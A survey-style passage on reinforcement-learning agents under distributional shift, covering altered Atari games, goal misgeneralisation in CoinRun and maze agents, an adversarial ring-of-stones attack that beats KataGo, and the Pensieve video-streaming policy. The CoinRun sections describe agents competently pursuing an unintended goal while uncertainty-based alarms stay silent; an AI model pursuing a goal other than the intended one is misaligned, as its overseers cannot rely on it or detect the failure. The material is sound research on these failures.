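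| Freeway, cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
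| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The zero scores in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are harder to interpret than the result in Pong, even though they look like the most dramatic failures. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her baby and also earns points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts makes the climb safe for a person who knows the goal is to reach the top, but it also removes the rewards an agent had learned to collect. PPO agents trained from scratch without these enemies also scored zero, because they never found the distant reward. The original agents had certainly not learned to rescue the baby, but the change simplified the game only for human players, since it made the game harder for PPO to learn.

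In Boxing, by contrast, losing an arm made the game harder for people too, so a drop in an agent's score is much weaker evidence that the agent relied on shortcuts.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The 2025 study was much larger. Its appendix lists 32 variations across 17 games, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 30. The paper also gives the number of human participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the analysis kept 128 of them. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents with various algorithms and network designs performed much worse on the modified games, while people generally did not. A few of the supposed simplifications did not help people either.

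IMPALA, an algorithm that trains a central network on experience from many copies of a game at once, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 variations, but its average remained above the human level. This is possible because an agent that starts at five times the human score and loses 60% of it still has twice the human score. The count of losses also depends on how they are calculated. The study's formula counts Bowling as a loss for IMPALA even though IMPALA's raw score went up.

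In the table above, PPO's Pong score fell from far above the human players' to about their level, since the people averaged −12.2 against the lazy opponent. The people were novices with plenty of room to improve, whereas an agent that already wins nearly every point can only stay level or fall. The human study is therefore stronger evidence about adaptation (people's scores held up after a change and agents' often did not) than about who plays the altered game best.

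The conditions also differed between people and agents. Participants in the 2025 study always played the original game before the altered version, so any benefit from practice would have raised their scores on the altered version. A sample page from the study also shows a description of the change, which the agents did not get. Practice may matter quite a lot. In the 2024 experiment, people gained nearly eight points in Freeway when only the colour of the cars changed, which should not make crossing the road any easier. With so few players, chance could also explain part of that gain.

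People also start the game knowing what a road is and that a stationary car can't run anyone over. An agent that began with random weights and has played a single game has no such knowledge. This makes the comparison badly unbalanced as a measure of how well two learning methods use the same experience. But it is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a trained agent after a small change, because the agent's lack of robustness matters more for that decision than why humans are robust. The title's claim about "Human Intelligence" is broader than either use requires, and the evidence for it comes from agents trained by reward on Atari games.

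### Agents that hold up better

One possible remedy is to give the agent the locations of objects, so that it doesn't have to infer them from coloured pixels. Before these tests, Davidson and Lake's *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* had shown that giving Rainbow hand-built information about objects substantially raised its score in Frostbite. In the 2025 study, agents with object-centred input were robust to colour changes but still failed under most changes in gameplay.

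Pong shows why the extra information may not help. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on different versions of the screen, and every agent scored a perfect 21 in the original game. Against the lazy opponent, an agent using ordinary pixels fell to −4.4, while an agent given a list of the objects' properties fell to −21, the worst possible score. The list gave the ball's position directly, but the agent relied on the wrong properties.

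Agents did much better when the researchers kept the picture but blacked out everything except the objects. They averaged 20 against the lazy opponent and 21 when the opponent was invisible. Agents given cruder masks, which replaced each object with a plain box, averaged between 8 and 12 against the lazy opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image-processing networks favour relations between nearby things, and that the ball, unlike the opponent's paddle, comes close to the agent's own paddle. This explanation fits the scores, but the experiment did not separate it from other explanations.

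The advantage did not carry over to every game. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, agents with masked input did about as well as the pixel agent on the original course. On a version with a straight river, the pixel agent's score fell from about 7,850 to 6,690, while the scores of all four kinds of masked agent fell from around 8,000 to below 3,000. The masks were meant to remove irrelevant detail, but they had also removed the river, so these agents had learned to fly without seeing its banks and probably had little way to detect that the course had changed.

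Later work has kept more of the image. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, give the network a separate layer marking the location of each kind of object. They report substantially better scores on altered Atari games, and that adding these layers to the raw pixels also beat pixels alone. Another approach uses vision networks already trained on other data and keeps them fixed while the agent learns to play. Agents built this way in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) coped better than ordinary ones with lazy-opponent Pong and with recoloured versions of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The tests covered only these two games, and most of the variations changed only colour.

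Standard agents still have this problem. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which allows changes that memory editing could not make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 of the games, and it lost performance on most modifications, including simplifications. They warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score need not mean poorer generalisation. In the tests, agents always took their top-ranked action. Doing this sharply lowered scores in one of Keshari's Procgen games, so part of the loss might disappear if the agents sampled their actions instead.

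Ordinary Atari play is still difficult for models that read text and images, though their general knowledge of roads and ball games might help them with the easier versions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes AtariBench, which gives such models 30-second stretches of 20 games and pauses the action while they decide. PPO agents still rank first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison is available. That ranking measures skill at the ordinary games, so a model could play Freeway worse than PPO and still score no lower when the cars stop.

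## CoinRun agents that run past the coin

After a shift, a policy can lose its skill, as many of the Atari agents did. It can also keep its skill but use it for something other than the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains goal misgeneralisation with this example.

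CoinRun can show both failures. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues changed the picture's contrast to illustrate a shift that makes the agent lose its skill. If the picture stays normal and only the coin's position changes, the agent still clears the obstacles but runs to the wrong place.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent competently pursues its behavioural objective but earns little reward under the intended objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. Neither definition assumes that the network represents a goal internally.

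An agent that stays competent under distributional shift can do worse than one that simply fails. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far below a random policy. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

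### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents ran and jumped to the end as before and generally ignored the coin.

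Training on varied levels taught the agents to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the rate at which agents missed it and ran to the end fell to roughly a third. Randomizing the coin's position in a larger share of levels reduced that rate further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be, and found that spreading it over the last 20% was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. Agents trained with a fixed coin earned almost the same reward when the coin was made invisible, so they mostly collected coins by running into them by chance.

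### Cheese, gems and keys

The same thing happened in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had always found cheese in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position slightly during training did not help much here. The mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region around the corner.

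In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no longer a clue. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

In the third environment, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than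 it earned a reward.

### What the value estimate had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested what PPO's value estimate, called the "critic", had learned in CoinRun. They compared its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an actor that maximized those values would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

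An agent that has run past the coin will earn nothing unless it turns back, but its value estimate rises as it nears the wall. This is some evidence of over-confidence as well as poor performance. Langosco and colleagues did not report the average gap between value estimates and returns, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Was the goal ever specified?

One can object that these agents did nothing wrong. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in the training levels, so "wrong" only means "not what the designer intended". The yellow gem is the clearest case, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call that result a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

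*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training can produce an agent that pursues an unintended goal if that goal and the intended one have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere. This applies to training methods that guarantee only a capable agent that does best in training. The proof does not establish how often this will happen.

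Shah and colleagues agree that the training data left the goal ambiguous, and distinguish this from a badly written reward, which would favour the unwanted behaviour even in training. The CoinRun reward is 10 for the coin and nothing for the wall in every level, including the test levels. The agent does badly by that reward, regardless of what the designer privately wanted.

The failure also occurs when training contains the information needed to tell the intended goal from the learned one. In a gridworld built by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains reward for apples and loses it to monsters, while shields only protect against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields, even though it also ate some apples and never earned reward for a shield. In 200-step episodes it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting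 shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had practised without monsters and did not have this problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested how often training levels must distinguish the two goals for agents to learn the right one. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner, and the share of levels where it was somewhere else varied. With ordinary training, agents kept running to the corner until that share reached about 10%. A version of keys and chests had a similar threshold, while about 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The objection therefore holds for the original CoinRun agents, which had no way to tell the two goals apart, but not for agents that saw the difference in several percent of their levels and still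 learned the wrong goal.

Another response to an ambiguous goal is to identify the possible goals and ask a person to choose. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm, in *CoinRun*. Their agent trained with the coin at the end of the level. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and ACE compared the new images with the old ones to produce two possible reward functions, one favouring the end of the level and the other favouring the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one example image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

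| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

Compared with the first row, the standard agent's 59% is unimpressive. Armstrong and colleagues' percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. ACE clearly helped, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method also needs access to the new environment before use, which isn't possible when the shift is unexpected.

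### Why an alarm can stay silent

An agent that runs smoothly past the coin doesn't hesitate, collide with anything or get stuck, so an alarm triggered by these signs of incompetence would miss the failure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea by letting a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was uncertain. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, then supplied the next action.

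The agent asked for help when its uncertainty crossed a threshold set from its behaviour in the training levels. The experiments compared five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities, including entropy. Over 1,000 test levels, asking for help always worked better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures, probably because it brought in the helper earlier.

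The action probabilities therefore gave little warning when the agent went wrong. This is consistent with over-confidence, although Trinh and colleagues did not measure how often the agent's most probable action was wrong at each probability level.

They also tried an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an input is. Using the policy network's internal features, the detector did better than the action probabilities but only about as well as random requests, and its alarms did not coincide with the coin's appearance. Using the raw image, it barely improved on the action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

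To find out what information was missing, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two rules for requesting help. This would be unrealistic in practice, but it shows what a good rule could achieve. The rule that received the screen image requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none without it. The rule that received the agent's internal features requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The network had apparently not learned to represent the coin. If so, an alarm based on those features could not respond to the coin at any threshold.

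### Predicting and preventing the failure

Ordinary training can leave a rare failure uncorrected because it maximises the average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training run that ends within 0.01 of the best possible return could produce such an agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead minimise the agent's regret on the worst possible mix of levels. If an agent always ran to the corner, an adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret would be large. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected return is within ε of the maximum on any mix of the available levels. The result assumes that the agent observes the whole level.

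In practice, a program estimates the agent's regret on many levels and trains it more on the levels where regret is highest. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The strongest version also edited levels and knew the exact best return for each. It worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the same method had to estimate the best return from past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. With no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, which a designer may never have considered.

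Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so it would be unsafe to generalise about which feature matters more.

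Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. Brown and Young's method gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training changes it. In a simplified version, each stage raises the values of the target's features equally until they total 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next target is a red cross, red already has 1 of the 2 points and the remaining point is split equally, so red rises to 1.5 and cross reaches only 0.5, compared with 1 if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. In the real agents too, the preference for the shared feature grew stronger while the preference for the new one stayed weak.

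The full method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the method, but its error was almost as low on training histories not used in the fit. All the agents used PPO in one kind of maze, and predicting a larger system's goals may be much harder.

Reading a policy before it is used can reveal gaps in what it has learned, if the policy is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy in the form of a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, in a lava gridworld where the goal never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned enough for that one map but not the general task of reaching the goal. When the goal or lava moved, the agent got stuck. This failure is closer to a loss of skill than to competent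 pursuit of the wrong goal, so it does not show that reading the policy would have caught the CoinRun failure.

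## Go programs beaten by opponents unlike those they trained against

Researchers changed the game in the Atari and CoinRun tests, but in a two-player game a new opponent can be enough to cause a distributional shift. After a Go program places a stone, the next position it faces depends on the opponent's reply, so for the program the opponent is part of the transition dynamics, p(s′∣s,a). A new opponent can change those probabilities while the board, the legal moves and the scoring stay the same.

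The strongest Go programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. KataGo, a leading open-source program, has a neural network with two main outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a value estimate, here the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations. Each "visit" in this search examines roughly one more position, which the network evaluates. Training pushes the move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and the value estimate towards the actual result of the game.

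Self-play supplies training data only for the kinds of position that two copies of the program reach against each other. Suppose each copy chooses among three of 200 legal moves at every turn. Over ten moves, that gives about 59,000 sequences out of roughly 10²³ legal ones. Most of the remaining sequences contain terrible moves, which a strong program can usually punish without having trained against them. But some positions are rare only because neither copy plays toward them, and training has had little chance to correct the program's mistakes in those positions.

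In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical versions can fail to converge. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who keeps learning to beat their own latest strategy can cycle endlessly through the three moves. Better Go players tend to beat all weaker ones, so some researchers expected strong Go programs to avoid this problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes opponents that are a clear exception, because they beat the Go program KataGo but lose to amateurs.

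### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played early versions of KataGo before later ones. It also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and fills the last empty points beside it. KataGo could usually prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. It then loses so many stones at once that it loses the game.

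In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started its small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not remove the weakness.

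| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman above about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows come from so few games that the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits. Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can repeat the network's mistake unless it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

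Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, a figure that *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised to 10%. Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs running at settings that should be superhuman. Those win rates are low, but a novice should almost never beat such programs, and the adversary earned a novice's ranking over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

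### Over 99% sure, and losing

KataGo's value estimate is a probability, so it can be compared with the results. Against the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

Looking only at lost games would make almost any forecaster seem over-confident, because every confident forecast of a win in those games was wrong. That bias is small here, since KataGo lost about 97% of its games at 4,096 visits.

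A game of Go ends when both players pass, and an earlier adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while it was behind on points. Over 250 games, after its last move, KataGo always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. KataGo had trained under the computer rules used to score these games, though a person might call the result a technicality because it depended on how those rules count stones that a human player would treat as dead. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games, close to the actual 98.8%.

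KataGo's value estimate could be wrong because the network evaluates the position badly, or only because the opponent is unlike those it trained against. The network learned from games between equals, so an estimate of 99% roughly means that a copy of KataGo would almost always beat another copy from that position. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game as 99%. He won that game, but he had lost the first from the same head start, and KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at this handicap. The figure presumably came from a Go program, and it holds only if the player with the head start is as strong as KataGo.

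The ring attack also involves a real misreading of the board. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team examined two sets of 25 lost games to find the last point in each at which KataGo could have saved the game. This was about six moves before the capture in one set and about eight in the other, where KataGo had searched more. If KataGo's estimate of its winning chances collapsed only one move before the capture, it had stayed high for several moves after the game was lost.

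The team also broke the ring in a real position by changing the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The ring itself therefore caused the error, regardless of who had built it. This error differs from the over-estimation that comes from taking the highest of many noisy values, because KataGo learns its value estimate from finished games.

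### Three attempted repairs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first repair in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of self-play games from hand-picked ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against the repaired network at 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

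Tseng and colleagues tested later networks from the same project and two other defences, training a new opponent against each finished defence. This is a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Won by the new opponent | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
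| The same network | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks on its predecessor, but lost more often at both levels of search. The two networks faced different opponents with different training schedules, so the newer one wasn't necessarily weaker. The December 2023 network also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an opponent that used no ring. That opponent got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from taking one back. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

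In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the adversaries it had already faced. But new adversaries kept beating it with rings that differed in size, position or the group inside. A person would find all of these about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

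The nine rounds provided some protection. An opponent trained separately, with 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defended version was weaker in ordinary play, losing to the original KataGo in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, which Wu had suggested might make large rings hard to judge, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. They judged the transformer about as strong as the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Wang and colleagues' original adversary still won 2.5% of games against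 it at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The compute figure in the table is high because the transformer had trained only briefly, but retraining the adversary still took less compute than training the transformer.

Convolution is therefore not the only cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network combining convolution and transformers that raised the win rate against a set of KataGo models from 53.6% to 60.9% on the full-size board. Tseng and colleagues report that this network also handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, but still made mistakes. They suspect self-play is a cause, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents has little incentive to explore strange positions. They suggest training against a population of different strategies. *Robust Agents in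 Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related method, MAESTRO, which varies the opponent and the environment together. Neither work tests such training on KataGo's ring problem.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* discusses whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs to fix, or has a huge number of errors that new adversaries will keep finding. Later results somewhat favor the second possibility. However, most of the successful attacks belong to one family, and more training might still make that family impractical to exploit.

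### Where this stood in 2025 and 2026

The weakness was still a standard example at the end of 2025. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists the attacks on KataGo among the known flaws in self-trained game programs. It studies solvers that prove their answers to local Go problems instead of estimating them.

In 2026 the KataGo project released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These gains are in ordinary play, where KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer doesn't settle whether the new networks are vulnerable either, since they left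 open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. Training a new adversary against the new networks would be a useful test of their robustness.

### Does a searched-for failure matter in ordinary use?

The 97% is arguably not a failure rate in the normal sense, because the adversary had unlimited access to a copy of KataGo's network and played about a million games to find a weakness, which ordinary opponents don't do. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. Human players also differ from the opponents KataGo met in self-play, and it copes with them extremely well. Shin won his match 2–1, but he needed the two-stone head start, a limit of 20 seconds on each of KataGo's moves, and a plan of avoiding fights to protect his lead.

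People can carry out the attack without a computer. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on a public server. The expert also won after giving that program head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including some whose networks are not public. So the attack is a general strategy, and later attackers do not have to repeat the work of finding it.

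Some failures can be found without looking for a weakness. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random and passed when passing would win. Letting that version search with just four visits per move made it much harder to beat, so this result is poor evidence about KataGo as people normally use it.

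How much the ring matters in practice depends on how often opponents build one. If ordinary opponents did so by accident in one game in 10,000, and KataGo lost every such game, it would lose 0.01% of its games this way. Someone who knows the trick can attempt it every time. The adversary's win rate is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen when an opponent gains from making the system fail, but a very poor guide to how often it would fail by accident. KataGo would probably be over-confident about an accidental ring too, because its network evaluates the board without any information about the opponent's intentions. Its predicted chance of winning would therefore probably give little warning in either case.

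## A video-streaming policy on real and unfamiliar networks

Internet connections vary so much that a video-streaming policy trained on one collection of them will be used on many others. Nobody designs this variation to make the policy fail, whereas Wang and colleagues designed their adversary to defeat KataGo. Video streaming is also unusual because researchers have tested learned policies on the public and have compared several ways to detect an unfamiliar network and hand control to a simpler rule.

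### Choosing the next few seconds of video

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates (amounts of data per second of video). A higher bitrate usually looks better but takes longer to download. The player keeps downloaded chunks in a buffer, which drains as the viewer watches. If the buffer runs out, the video stalls until the next chunk arrives. Before each download, a program must choose a bitrate without knowing how fast the connection will be.

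Researchers usually score these choices with a formula for "quality of experience", or QoE. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this common version:

QoE = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, and Tₙ is the number of seconds the video stalls while that chunk downloads. The last term penalises switching between bitrates. The weight μ determines how much stalls matter. He and Liu (2026) set it to 4.3 in *NSMA*.

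Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds of video, the last chunk had a bitrate of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), and the next chunk lasts 4 seconds. A 3 Mbit/s version of that chunk contains 12 megabits. If the connection delivers 2 Mbit/s, the download takes 6 seconds, the buffer runs out after 5, and the viewer waits for 1 second. The chunk scores 3 − 4.3 − 2 = −3.3. Staying at 1 Mbit/s would have scored 1, with no stall or switch. If the connection delivers 4 Mbit/s, the 3 Mbit/s version arrives in 3 seconds and scores 3 − 2 = 1. This is the same score as staying at 1 Mbit/s, but the next chunk can then score 3 without another switch. The right choice depends on how fast the connection is likely to be over the next several chunks.

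In 2017, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh introduced Pensieve, a neural network that learns this task by reinforcement learning. It trains in a simulator that replays traces, which are recordings of how a connection's speed changed over time. Its observation includes the buffer level, recent speeds and download times, and the sizes of the available versions. The network outputs a probability for each bitrate, and training also produces a value estimate. On a different network connection, the same choice leads to different download times, so the transition dynamics in the five-part scheme have changed.

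An older alternative is a hand-written rule based only on how full the buffer is. The fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk the rule allows. The rule isn't trained on traces, so it has no training to become outdated on a new network, though it can still make bad choices there.

### Pensieve on a public television site

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested both programs on Puffer, a free website that streams six television channels live. The site randomly assigned each visit to one of five programs, and viewers did not know which one. The main experiment covered about eight months of 2019 and 13.1 years of viewing time. The researchers measured picture quality in decibels (dB), based on how closely the compressed picture matched the original.

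| Program | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a neural network's forecast of download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer rule | Looks at the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Learned policy | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

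Pensieve stalled for about 6.1 seconds per hour and the buffer rule for about 6.8. Chance could easily explain that gap of about 10%, because the 95% margins of error on the programs' stall rates were between ±13% and ±21%. Only 4% of streams stalled at all, so even 2.6 years of viewing per program gives an imprecise estimate. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.3 dB lower. In 2019, Yan, Ayers and colleagues reported the same two stall rates and the same quality gap (16.5 against 16.8 dB) in an earlier version of the paper, which used 8.5 years of viewing.

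When Yan and colleagues replayed recorded American broadband speeds in an emulator, Pensieve stalled less than any of the other programs. With real viewers, its performance did not collapse, but it no longer had a clear lead over a rule based only on the buffer.

Part of the gap in picture quality may arise because Pensieve maximised bitrate, while the other four programs had data on the picture quality of every version they could choose. A higher bitrate doesn't always give a proportionally better picture. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because the buffer rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve. Pensieve's only other advantage over the buffer rule was slightly less variation in picture quality from chunk to chunk.

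Unfamiliar connection speeds were another possible cause. Pensieve had trained on American broadband traces and Norwegian mobile traces, and the broadband speeds differed markedly from those on Puffer. In early 2020, Yan and colleagues trained a new version on traces from Puffer itself and ran it alongside the old version for a month. It did better than the old version but still significantly worse than the buffer rule.

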